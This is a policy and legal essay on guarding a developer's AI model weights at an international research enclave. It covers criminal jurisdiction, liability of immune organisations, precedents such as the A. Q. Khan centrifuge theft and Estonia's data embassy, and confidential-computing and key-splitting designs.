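The United States can sanction people and companies that its courts cannot reach. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They included Ding's own company and an investment firm that runs programmes for entrepreneurs. According to China Money Network, Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions might deter a French start-up that needed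 American investors from accepting stolen weights, but they would have less effect on a government laboratory.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

The best precedent for theft from a multinational technical project is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who took secret designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands. The centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations but can also enrich it for bombs.

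Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, agreeing to develop centrifuges together. Their joint company, Urenco, had a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. A committee of the three governments had to decide questions about classification and security unanimously, according to the treaty text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The committee had no police or court of its own, so the partners depended on the country where a theft took place to investigate and prosecute it.

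In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was the main subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch branch, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating German documents on a new centrifuge. A Pakistani citizen was thus reading German secrets on Dutch soil while employed by a company that had not signed the treaty. An enclave would have similar outsiders, such as the contractors who repair its cooling system or supply its software.

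Khan's employer became suspicious and moved him to another job in 1975. At the end of that year he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not return. Ruud Lubbers, who was economy minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. If Lubbers was right, the Netherlands had the clearest jurisdiction but passed up a chance to arrest Khan as a favour to an ally. Intelligence services might be tempted to make the same request about a researcher they suspected of stealing weights for a rival power.

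A Dutch inquiry reported in 1980 that security at Urenco and FDO had been lax, according to WISE International. It found that Khan had smuggled out blueprints and had been able to obtain sensitive equipment through his contacts even after he left. The partners had begun to revise their rules by then, and in October 1979 a working group of the three governments met to discuss changes to security and classification. NonPro Archive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) records the group's complaint that the committee had asked Urenco, rather than the group itself, to report on how the partners applied the classification rules.

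Dutch prosecutors eventually charged Khan over letters in which he had asked former colleagues for confidential information, a charge that was easier to prove than the original theft. In 1983 a court in Amsterdam sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. The prosecutors did not try again, partly because they had no way of serving a summons on him in Pakistan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Dawn reports that the judge who had sentenced him later asked to see the files and learned that they had disappeared from the court's archive.

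Pakistan had no reason to hand Khan over. Its president had named Khan's laboratory after him in 1981. Dutch courts did convict Henk Slebos, a friend from Khan's student days who sent goods to Pakistan, but Slebos lived in the Netherlands.

The partners could not take back what Khan had learned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 2004 Khan admitted passing nuclear secrets to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years and a large factory to enrich uranium. Someone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run the model and send copies to other countries the same day. An enclave should therefore put most of its effort into preventing theft, and use prosecution mainly to deter people who intend to stay within reach of a court.

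### The example at each site

In the table, R is France and D is the United States. The entries apply if the host recognises the international body and gives its visiting researchers the protection that UN experts have.

| Site of the enclave | Who may enter for evidence | Who may arrest her | Which crimes are available | If she is already in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises in California (H is also D) | FBI with a warrant | FBI; a visiting expert only after waiver | US trade-secret theft; economic espionage if prosecutors can prove a link to a foreign government | France refuses extradition but can try her; she risks arrest in third countries |
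| Government laboratory in Britain | British police, with the government's cooperation | British police; a visiting expert only after waiver | Fraud, computer misuse and secrecy offences; US trade-secret crimes only if part of the plan took place in the United States | France refuses extradition but can try her if Britain shares the evidence |
| International organisation in Geneva | Swiss police, with the organisation's consent | Swiss police outside the building, or inside with consent; a visiting expert only after waiver | Swiss data and business-secret offences, both with gaps; US trade-secret crimes only if part of the plan took place in the United States | France refuses extradition but can try her if the organisation releases its records |

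## Who answers to the developer for a leak

Convicting the researcher who took the weights would bring the developer little money. Restitution like Linwei Ding's would cover very little of the loss of a frontier model. To recover more, the developer would need a claim against someone richer, such as the institute that sent her, the government that ran the site or the organisation that was supposed to guard it.

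### On the developer's own premises

If the French scientist copied the weights in California, the developer could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It could also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a stolen secret claim its losses and the thief's gains. A judge can add up to twice that sum if the theft was wilful and malicious, and in extraordinary cases can have the drive holding the weights seized before the thief learns of the lawsuit. But the Act protects only secrets that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, so her lawyers would ask how carefully the developer had guarded its building.

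The Act is most useful against a company that exploits the secret. Motorola won more than $400 million in trade-secret damages from Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer that had hired engineers who took Motorola's files with them. In 2024 a federal appeals court largely upheld the award and ruled that civil claims can cover conduct abroad on the same terms as the criminal charges. Unlike a scientist, a start-up that sold access to a stolen model would have customers and bank accounts that a court could reach.

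The developer would do better to sue her institute, but it belongs to the French government, and American law makes foreign governments immune from most lawsuits that don't concern their commercial activity. A judge might well decide that a research visit is not commercial. The developer should therefore refuse to admit her until the institute has waived its immunity in writing, accepted liability for its staff and agreed on a court or arbitrators. Many institutes could not cover that liability without a guarantee from their ministry.

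### When a host government ran the site

Since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, companies have been able to sue the British government for breach of contract and for most civil wrongs, although they cannot use bailiffs to enforce a judgment. A claim over deliberate theft would be harder to win. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge and not doing his job. A government laboratory could argue the same about an employee who stole model weights, and its argument would be stronger for a visiting researcher it did not employ.

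The developer would then have to prove that the laboratory itself had been careless, and the evidence of how it guards its machines might be secret. A contract that makes the host liable for any copy that leaves the building, whoever took it, would avoid both problems.

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for the negligence of federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. Government lawyers would probably argue that choosing guards and granting clearances involve such judgement. The developer might have a constitutional claim instead. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. This ruling would help the developer if officials had passed its model to a competitor, but would help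 less if a thief had got past guards who were trying to stop her.

If the host is a third state, an investment treaty might let the developer take that state to international arbitration. The United States has such an agreement with Singapore but not with Britain. Even under the Singapore agreement, arbitrators might doubt that lending a model for research counts as an investment.

### When the organisation is immune from suit

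The 1946 Convention that protects the UN from lawsuits also requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other private-law disputes, and for disputes involving officials whose immunity the Secretary-General has not waived. This duty is in Section 29, which South Africa has reproduced in its *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act, 2001*.

Section 29 does not set up a tribunal or define which ways of settling disputes are appropriate. In July 1994, forty-eight years after adopting the Convention, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on what procedures existed, according to the UN's *Procedures in place for implementation of article VIII, section 29*. UN contracts with suppliers normally provide for arbitration, but people without a contract can go uncompensated. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused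 to consider the victims' claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN would keep its immunity even if it had breached section 29. A developer would have a contract, but it should make sure that the arbitration clause covers leaks as well as unpaid bills.

#### Waite and Kennedy

In Europe, human rights law puts some pressure on organisations to offer an alternative to the courts. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers employed by outside companies had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt since 1977. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that German law had made them its employees. The German courts dismissed the case because the agency was immune, and the men complained that Germany had denied them access to a court.

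The judges ruled unanimously against the programmers. They accepted that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, but considered whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights to be "a material factor". They found that the programmers did, because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out.

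A developer could use this reasoning against an organisation in Geneva or The Hague that offered no arbitration. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused to recognise the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a dispute with an employee, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the European Court of Human Rights held that immunity can be lawful even if the victims have no other remedy. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the immunity of NATO's military headquarters against a claim by a fuel supplier. The argument is weaker still in Singapore, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

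The space agency's rules provide for arbitration of disputes over most written contracts. But if the agency causes damage in some other way, only a member state can take the claim to the agency's international tribunal, and an American company would have no member state to do this for it.

#### Jam and the limits of commercial activity

A 1945 American statute gives international organisations designated by the president the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which was almost complete at the time. Since 1976, people have been able to sue foreign governments over commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Courts disagreed for decades about whether this change also applied to international organisations.

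The case closest to a leak of weights is the Third Circuit's *Oss Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010). A New Jersey software company accused the agency of giving its licensed programs to third parties without permission. The agency claimed absolute immunity. The judges saw no good reason to give states more immunity when they act through an organisation than when they act alone. The licences were plainly commercial, so the judges let the case go ahead.

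Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took the same view of the statute in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank group, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution, relying on an internal audit that criticised the IFC's supervision of the project. The IFC objected that such suits would let one member's courts second-guess decisions that all the members had made together. The justices held, seven to one, that the IFC did not have absolute immunity. But they described the statute as a default rule, which an organisation's charter can replace with full immunity, as the charters of the UN and the International Monetary Fund do.

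The villagers lost anyway. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that their complaint was really about how the plant operated in India, even though the IFC had approved the loan in the United States. It compared their case to that of an American who bought a rail pass at home, was injured by a train in Austria and sued the Austrian state railway in the United States without success. The court also held that the IFC had not waived its immunity, although its charter says that people may sue it. On 25 April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. A further filing that May, published by EarthRights (2022), cites a newer decision that allowed Cuban doctors to sue the Pan American Health Organization over payments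 it handled through Washington, but the filing does not appear to have revived the villagers' claim.

A developer that sued in California over a theft in Geneva would be in much the same position as the injured passenger, because the theft and any careless guarding would have happened abroad. American law also allows suits over commercial acts abroad that have a "direct effect" in the United States, and the developer could argue that its loss as an American company was such an effect, which was not at issue in the villagers' appeal. But courts have often held that a company's financial loss at home is not enough, and a treaty that gave the organisation full immunity would defeat the argument.

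The software company's licences suggest a simpler approach. The first required disputes to go to arbitration in Princeton, and in the later ones the space agency expressly accepted the courts of New Jersey. A developer needs a clause that specific, because the general wording in the IFC's charter did not help the villagers.

### How the chemical weapons treaty handles company secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most developed scheme for protecting industrial secrets held by an international body. It starts by limiting what inspectors learn at a company's plant. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets them request only the information they need and bars them from recording unrelated information they happen to see. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. An AI body could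 hardly limit itself to part of a model, but it could leave the weights in one room.

#### Classification and clearance

At the OPCW, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could cause damage. Staff then grade it at one of three levels. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), they consider how much harm disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage it could give someone else.

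OPCW staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing anyone to see information about activities on its territory. A developer would want to receive this notice directly, because it would recognise a rival's former engineer sooner than its government would.

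#### Investigation and waiver

The Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach, or whenever a state alleges one. The detailed policy, OPCW (2017), defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or the consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk is a violation even if nothing leaks. The Director-General can suspend a suspected employee. He should tell the states involved in writing as soon as he decides to investigate, and send them a progress report if the investigation takes longer than three months. That timetable may suit a dispute about a chemical process, but a thief could spread a model's weights around the world on the first day.

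An employee found responsible for a leak faces disciplinary measures, and a former employee can lose benefits such as those from the staff savings fund. The Director-General considers waiving immunity only for a serious breach, once he has established who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. Unless he waives it, the company cannot sue the employee either.

#### Disputes and liability

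The company has almost no role. It cannot force an investigation, and its representatives take part in one only if their government nominates them. A dispute between a state and the OPCW over a breach goes to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of twenty people nominated by member states, four from each of five regions. The panel tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only between two states that have both agreed to one. It does not appear to have had any disputes to settle so far.

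The company would also get no money from the OPCW. The annex says that the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to the member states. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not cover outsiders who break in through badly maintained computers, but the OPCW's immunity would probably keep that argument out of court.

Chemical companies put up with these terms because the law obliges them to admit inspectors, and because the inspectors see only part of their operations. A developer that lends its model voluntarily can refuse the terms. It should probably accept the OPCW's rules on classification and clearance, ask for the right to start an investigation itself, and reject the exclusion of liability.

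### An intrusion the UN did not announce

In 2019 hackers broke into UN computer networks in Geneva and Vienna. They compromised at least 40 servers, according to an internal report dated 20 September and cited in ITPro's *United Nations hit by possible state-sponsored attack*. Some of the servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which collects sensitive information about abuses by governments. The hackers also reached systems that manage passwords and firewalls, according to *UN data has been compromised*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

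The public found out four months later, and only because someone leaked the report to the news agency The New Humanitarian. On 29 January 2020 a UN spokesman confirmed the intrusion and said the hackers had not obtained confidential information. That is hard to reconcile with Inquirer Technology's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020), an Associated Press story that says nobody knows how much data the hackers took. The spokesman said the UN had not announced the breach because it could not determine exactly what had happened.

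A company that loses personal data in the European Union must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours. No regulator could enforce that rule against the UN, which has immunity. The rule would also do little for a developer, since model weights are not usually personal data. An immune organisation can still choose to disclose a breach. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross found an intrusion affecting more than 515,000 people and announced it the next day.

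If a government was behind an intrusion, it may have broken the organisation's founding treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* argues that an organisation's inviolable premises include the computer networks housed in its buildings. But the organisation itself would have to make that complaint, and it might prefer not to admit the intrusion.

The loan contract should require the organisation to tell the developer within, say, 24 hours of suspecting a breach, without waiting to confirm it. The developer could then withdraw its decryption keys, search public sites for copies and ask cloud companies to watch for anyone running the model. It could also start strengthening the safeguards on its current products, because a thief who can examine the weights may find ways around them.

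### Arbitration, insurance and state guarantees

Arbitration would avoid the IFC's objection to lawsuits, since no member's courts would judge the other members. The parties could also keep the hearings private. The United States gave the Organization of American States full immunity in return for assurances that the organization would provide other ways to settle disputes. An enclave's host could insist on the same assurances before granting immunity.

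The clause would have to deal with evidence, because the developer could not prove much without the organisation's logs. If the organisation withheld them, the clause could let the arbitrators infer that they would have hurt its case. The developer would also have to show that the thief took the enclave's copy and not one of the developer's own. It could mark the enclave's copy with tiny changes to the weights, but the copy's hash would then no longer match the public model's, and researchers want to compare the two. The two sides could compare the hashes before marking the copy, with witnesses from both present for each step.

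A developer that wins an award may be unable to collect it, because the organisation's property would normally be immune from seizure. An enclave the size of the Federation of American Scientists' proposed testing centre also could not pay a claim for billions from its own budget.

Insurance would cover only part of the gap. Many cyber policies exclude the value of stolen trade secrets and pay mainly for investigators, lawyers and repairs. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves, but since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks.

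That leaves the member states, which would have to promise payment in the treaty. The International Tin Council's creditors sued its members, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the members did not owe the Council's debts. The creditors eventually settled for part of what they had claimed. The space liability treaty of 1972, by contrast, lets the state making a claim demand agreed compensation from an international organisation's members if the organisation fails to pay within six months.

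European nuclear law offers a way to share the cost. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault, usually for at least €700 million, and must have insurance or other financial security. If that does not cover the damage, the host state contributes, and then all the member states do, up to a total of €1.5 billion. An enclave could use the same three layers with smaller sums. Taxpayers might reasonably object to guaranteeing the property of very rich companies, so the developer should bear the first part of any loss.

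### Whether money can repair the loss

Money can compensate the developer for some of its losses. If a rival sells the stolen model cheaply, accountants can estimate the lost sales. The contract could fix the model's value on the day the developer delivers the weights and reduce it every month, since a newer model will eventually make the old one less valuable. Both sides would then avoid a long argument about what an unreleased model might have earned.

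Compensating the developer would not make anybody delete a copy. A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to stop using the weights, but not a foreign intelligence service or thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded them. Some of those people might remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack a hospital. The hospital would have a better claim to public money than the developer. The nuclear conventions similarly provide compensation to the public for an accident, but not to the operator for its ruined reactor.

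Compensation is probably more useful for preventing leaks than for making up the loss afterwards. Governments that would have to pay for a leak have a reason to spend more on guards and to listen when security staff ask for better locks. A compensation fund could strengthen that incentive by having independent inspectors try to break into the enclave each year and raising members' contributions if the inspectors succeed.

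## Arrangements that divide control of one facility

Several parties can divide control of an enclave. For example, Switzerland could lease a building to an international organisation, which could install its own machines there. The organisation could then run an American company's model weights, using a decryption key shared by people in three countries. If different parties control the land, building, machines, keys, weights, staff and applicable law, anyone who wants to take the model needs somebody else's help.

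The disadvantage is that each of these parties may be able to stop the work. The landlord can end the lease, and whoever holds part of the key can refuse to use it. The parties therefore have to decide, for each part of the enclave, whether they are more worried about theft or interruption.

### Data embassies

Luxembourg hosts Estonia's backup servers in the first data embassy, a protected room in one state for another state's computers. Estonia wanted one after large cyberattacks in 2007. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), a bill in Luxembourg's parliament, contains the agreement between the two countries. Luxembourg leases the room to Estonia, which owns the equipment in it. According to OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, the Luxembourg government owns the data centre, but an Estonian agency is responsible for the data embassy's security.

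Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room where Estonia stores its data without the approval of Estonia's representative, although they can presume approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities. Article 6 of the two countries' agreement classes everything Estonia stores there as Estonia's archives, so no judge has to decide whether it qualifies, as one might have to for model weights. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask explains that Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the ordinary treaty on embassies applied.

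The agreement gives individuals no immunity, which makes sense for a room of backup servers. If an enclave had the same rule, police could arrest a thief at the gate without waiting for a waiver, but researchers from rival states might refuse to come without some protection for their official work.

Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must guard them as it does its own archives until a lawful representative appears. An enclave would need a similar rule in case the developer went bankrupt and several creditors claimed the weights.

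Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. These are friendly countries storing their own data, so no serious conflict between host and guest has tested the arrangement.

#### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would extend the idea to companies. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law in April and May 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub:

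- A private hub would be for a foreign government's exclusive use, with immunities that the two states agree by treaty.
- An extended hub would let a foreign company host data under foreign law. The foreign government would have to sign a treaty and guarantee that the company followed the rules.
- A virtual hub would let a cloud provider put a customer's content under the law and courts of the customer's own country.

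An international organisation would have trouble using a virtual hub, because the provider could choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and the organisation may not be domiciled or incorporated in any country. If the developer were the customer, American courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over its weights in Riyadh. Chinese researchers probably would not like that, though the developer might.

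The Saudi government would keep considerable power. It could act against content in a virtual hub if it reasonably thought that hosting it could harm the Kingdom "or any other state". A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities might meet that test. The government could end any arrangement to protect national security. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that a virtual hub's protection might last only 120 days after termination, while a treaty would set the period for the other hubs. Local authorities could also intervene in a private hub in an emergency.

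The law still appears to be a draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not enacted it, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (July 2026) does not include it in its list of new AI and data rules.

#### The World Economic Forum's framework

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, offers governments a framework for negotiating data embassies. The framework covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. The paper contrasts treaties like Estonia's, which offer strong protection, with national laws like Bahrain's, which a host can pass faster but can also repeal without the other country's consent.

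Several of the framework's suggestions would suit an enclave. The parties should log every request the host makes for access, have a joint commission review the audit results, and rehearse their response to a power failure or cyberattack. The framework also recommends that guests be able to move their data out easily, so that no host can trap them. That suggestion would need changing, because an enclave's developer will want it to be nearly impossible to move the weights out, and will prefer to send a fresh copy to any new site.

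### Scottish law at a Dutch air base

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Libya refused to hand over two suspects for trial in Britain or the United States, and those countries refused to give Libya the evidence it needed to try them itself, according to *Trial of Lockerbie Suspects Before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands* (1998). The solution was to hold a trial under Scottish law in a third country, the Netherlands.

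The Netherlands provided Camp Zeist, a former American air base near Utrecht. Under the treaty in Tractatenblad (1998), the Dutch treaty series, it agreed to host the Scottish court only for this trial and only while it lasted. Scottish judges sat without a jury, and Scottish police worked inside the compound. In January 2001 the judges convicted one man and acquitted the other. Overheid.nl's *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* lists the treaty as ending on 15 March 2002, the day after the convicted man lost his appeal.

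Camp Zeist remained Dutch territory, but the Netherlands allowed a Scottish court to work there. Libya could accept Scottish law once the trial was outside Scotland, which ended a deadlock that had lasted years. Similarly, an American developer might accept an enclave in Geneva if an American court could sit there to try anyone who stole the developer's model weights.

Switzerland would probably refuse to host a standing foreign court for visiting scientists. That would be a much larger concession than the court at Camp Zeist, which was for one trial and had the UN Security Council's backing. Switzerland could more easily fill the gaps in its own criminal law.

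The treaty also provided for observers nominated by the UN Secretary-General. One of them, the Austrian philosopher Hans Köchler, publicly called the trial unfair, but he had no power over the result. Observers at an enclave could likewise expose a problem without being able to fix it.

### Jurisdiction on the International Space Station

The states that built the International Space Station agreed in 1998 on whose law would apply in it. Each partner registers the modules it provides. Under Article 5 of the agreement, each keeps jurisdiction over its modules and over its own nationals anywhere on the station (text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency).

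Article 21 applies the same idea to intellectual property. An invention made in Japan's laboratory module counts as made in Japan, even if the inventor is American. A partner also may not use its secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor from seeking a patent in another partner state that can keep the application secret. An enclave could likewise assign each team's room to a state, which would settle in advance whose patent law covers a new research method. It could also adapt the secrecy rule to stop the host from classifying visitors' discoveries.

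Article 22 gives the suspect's own country the first claim to prosecute a crime. If the crime endangers another partner's citizen, or happens in or damages another partner's module, the two countries must consult if the affected country asks. The affected country can prosecute if, within 90 days or another agreed period, the suspect's country either consents or fails to give assurances that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors.

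If an enclave adopted this rule and a French researcher stole an American model, France would have to promise to put the case to its prosecutors or let the United States claim jurisdiction. But France could still refuse to extradite her, and its prosecutors could still decide that the evidence was weak. A ninety-day deadline is also far too long for stolen weights, and a few days would be better.

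No real dispute appears to have tested the rule. In 2019 an American astronaut's estranged wife accused her of accessing a bank account from the station, but prosecutors later charged the wife with lying. Both women were American, so no other country had a claim. The partners also had an advantage that an enclave lacks, because orbit has no host state that must give up part of its authority.

### Uranium in someone else's warehouse

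The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel because of a political dispute or another exceptional disruption. The uranium is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, part of Kazakhstan's national nuclear company. The plant's staff store and guard it under Kazakh law, but the IAEA's Director General decides whether a country may receive any.

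The IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan took almost a decade to set up. The IAEA's board approved it in 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in 2015, and the uranium arrived in 2019. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA also negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. An AI enclave could send model weights over an encrypted link, but it would face similar transit problems with imported chips.

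In an enclave arranged this way, the developer would own the weights while a national laboratory stored them. The IAEA can check its property by counting and weighing steel cylinders, but no such check would reveal that the laboratory had copied the weights.

### Centrifuges that the host may not open

Uranium enrichment plants offer a closer comparison, because their owners also have a design to protect. At Tricastin in southern France, the French company Orano runs a plant with centrifuges based on technology from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company. Under a 2005 treaty between France and the three Urenco states, Orano receives the centrifuges as "black boxes". It can run them but may not open them or learn how they work, even though it owns half of the company that makes them. Urenco withholds the design from its American hosts in a similar way at its plant in New Mexico.

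International inspectors can check such plants without opening the centrifuges. They measure the uranium that goes in and comes out, and can visit the halls at short notice to look for unauthorised changes to the pipework.

An enclave could impose the same restriction on its host, whose technicians would supply electricity and cooling but never open a computer cabinet. Researchers need more access than that, because they can already do black-box testing, which measures only a model's inputs and outputs, from home. Sealing the machines also doesn't protect secrets kept elsewhere. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from documents in the Netherlands, and a locked casing at a customer's plant would not have stopped him.

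### How computers can divide control

A locked cabinet would not normally stop an operator from reading the computer's memory through software. *Double Blind Evals* explains how confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer puts unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing reports. The chip also creates a temporary key at the start of each protected session, uses it to encrypt everything in the session's memory, and destroys it when the session ends.

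The developer and the researchers still need to know what software is running before they send their secrets to the machine. Attestation tells them in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
2. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a random number supplied by the person asking, which shows that the report is not an old one.
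3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against those of software it trusts. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, anyone can work out what the hashes should be.
4. If everything matches, each side sends its data through an encrypted connection that only that session can read.

According to the paper, the machine's operator would need the manufacturer's help to cheat. This is probably too optimistic if the operator has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use such keys to forge attestation reports. Both manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside the technology's intended protections, so an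 enclave would still need guards and sealed cabinets.

#### Splitting a key

The parties can also divide the key that decrypts the weights, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. Someone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as *y* = 7*x* + 42, and gives three people one point each: (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the method uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

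With an enclave, each person would check the machine's attestation report and then send the machine their share of the key. The machine would combine the shares in protected memory and unlock the weights, so nobody in the building would see the whole key.

### What the Gemini test kept secret

The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite needed only one Nvidia chip and an Intel processor. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the MLCommons prompts. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft, which runs code only after both sides approve it.

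That rule creates a difficulty because each side may want to hide parts of its code. The software can check that a hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The other side then knows the limits on the hidden code without learning exactly what it does.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither side saw the other's secrets, and Google could not see the model's replies. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an earlier version, but only with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public data.

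The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of its proprietary code was too hard to replace with public functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not fully check that code. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of one layer of the operating software. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The security argument depends on the operator of the computers having no reason to cheat, but Google both operated the computers and owned the model. The test is good evidence that willing partners can work this way, but weaker evidence that the method would stop a developer determined to see the questions.

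The protection slows the computers by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and would probably take even more if researchers wrote new code every day. Larger models would also need many protected chips working together, which the paper leaves for future work.

### From questions to the model's insides

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a similar system for examining a model's internal computations. Evaluators would work through a standard interface that gives them useful measurements but never the weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away. The paper offers three layouts that distribute trust differently, so that developers with different worries might each find one acceptable. It describes the protected hardware as ready for use and recommends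 a pilot facility, but somebody still has to build and test the interface.

Such an interface would suit measurements its designers had foreseen, but a researcher with a new idea might have to wait for someone to add the tool she needed.

Hardware that two rival governments both trust will take longer to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI systems. It proposes small "trusted clusters", groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The clusters would analyse data from devices attached to each side's AI chips, without exposing the models to the other side. An enclave could use the same idea for its main computers. Each side could inspect a random sample of the machines before installation and put its own seal on the rest, and the room could have two locks.

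Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on several such methods, but warn that cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need far less preparation. This suggests that an enclave opening soon should use protected chips to supplement guards and honest employees.

### One design that combines these methods

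Suppose an international organisation studies an American model in Geneva. The parties could divide the facility like this:

| Part of the facility | Who would hold it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Switzerland, which leases the building to the organisation | Estonia's data embassy |
| Machines | The organisation; Swiss technicians may not open them | Centrifuges at Tricastin |
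| Weights | The developer owns them, and the organisation stores a copy | The IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan |
| Decryption key | The developer, the organisation and a trustee in Norway; any two can unlock the weights | None this close |
| Staff | The organisation employs the guards; participating states send researchers | CERN |
| Law | Swiss law, with an agreed order for prosecutions | The space station |

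The organisation would decide who could enter, with the usual exceptions for fires and repairs.

No party could use the key alone, but any two could keep the research going if the third withdrew. If the United States ordered the developer to stop cooperating, the organisation and the trustee could still unlock the copy in Geneva. If Swiss officials raided the organisation's offices, they would get only one share. This reduces the conflict between protecting the key from the host state and protecting it from the home state, but the developer loses its veto, so the organisation and the trustee could unlock the model for work the developer had never agreed to. Strict instructions to the trustee, such as to send its share only to machines running approved software, would help. A developer that insisted on a veto would in effect give its home state one too. It might demand a veto for its newest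 model but not for an older one.

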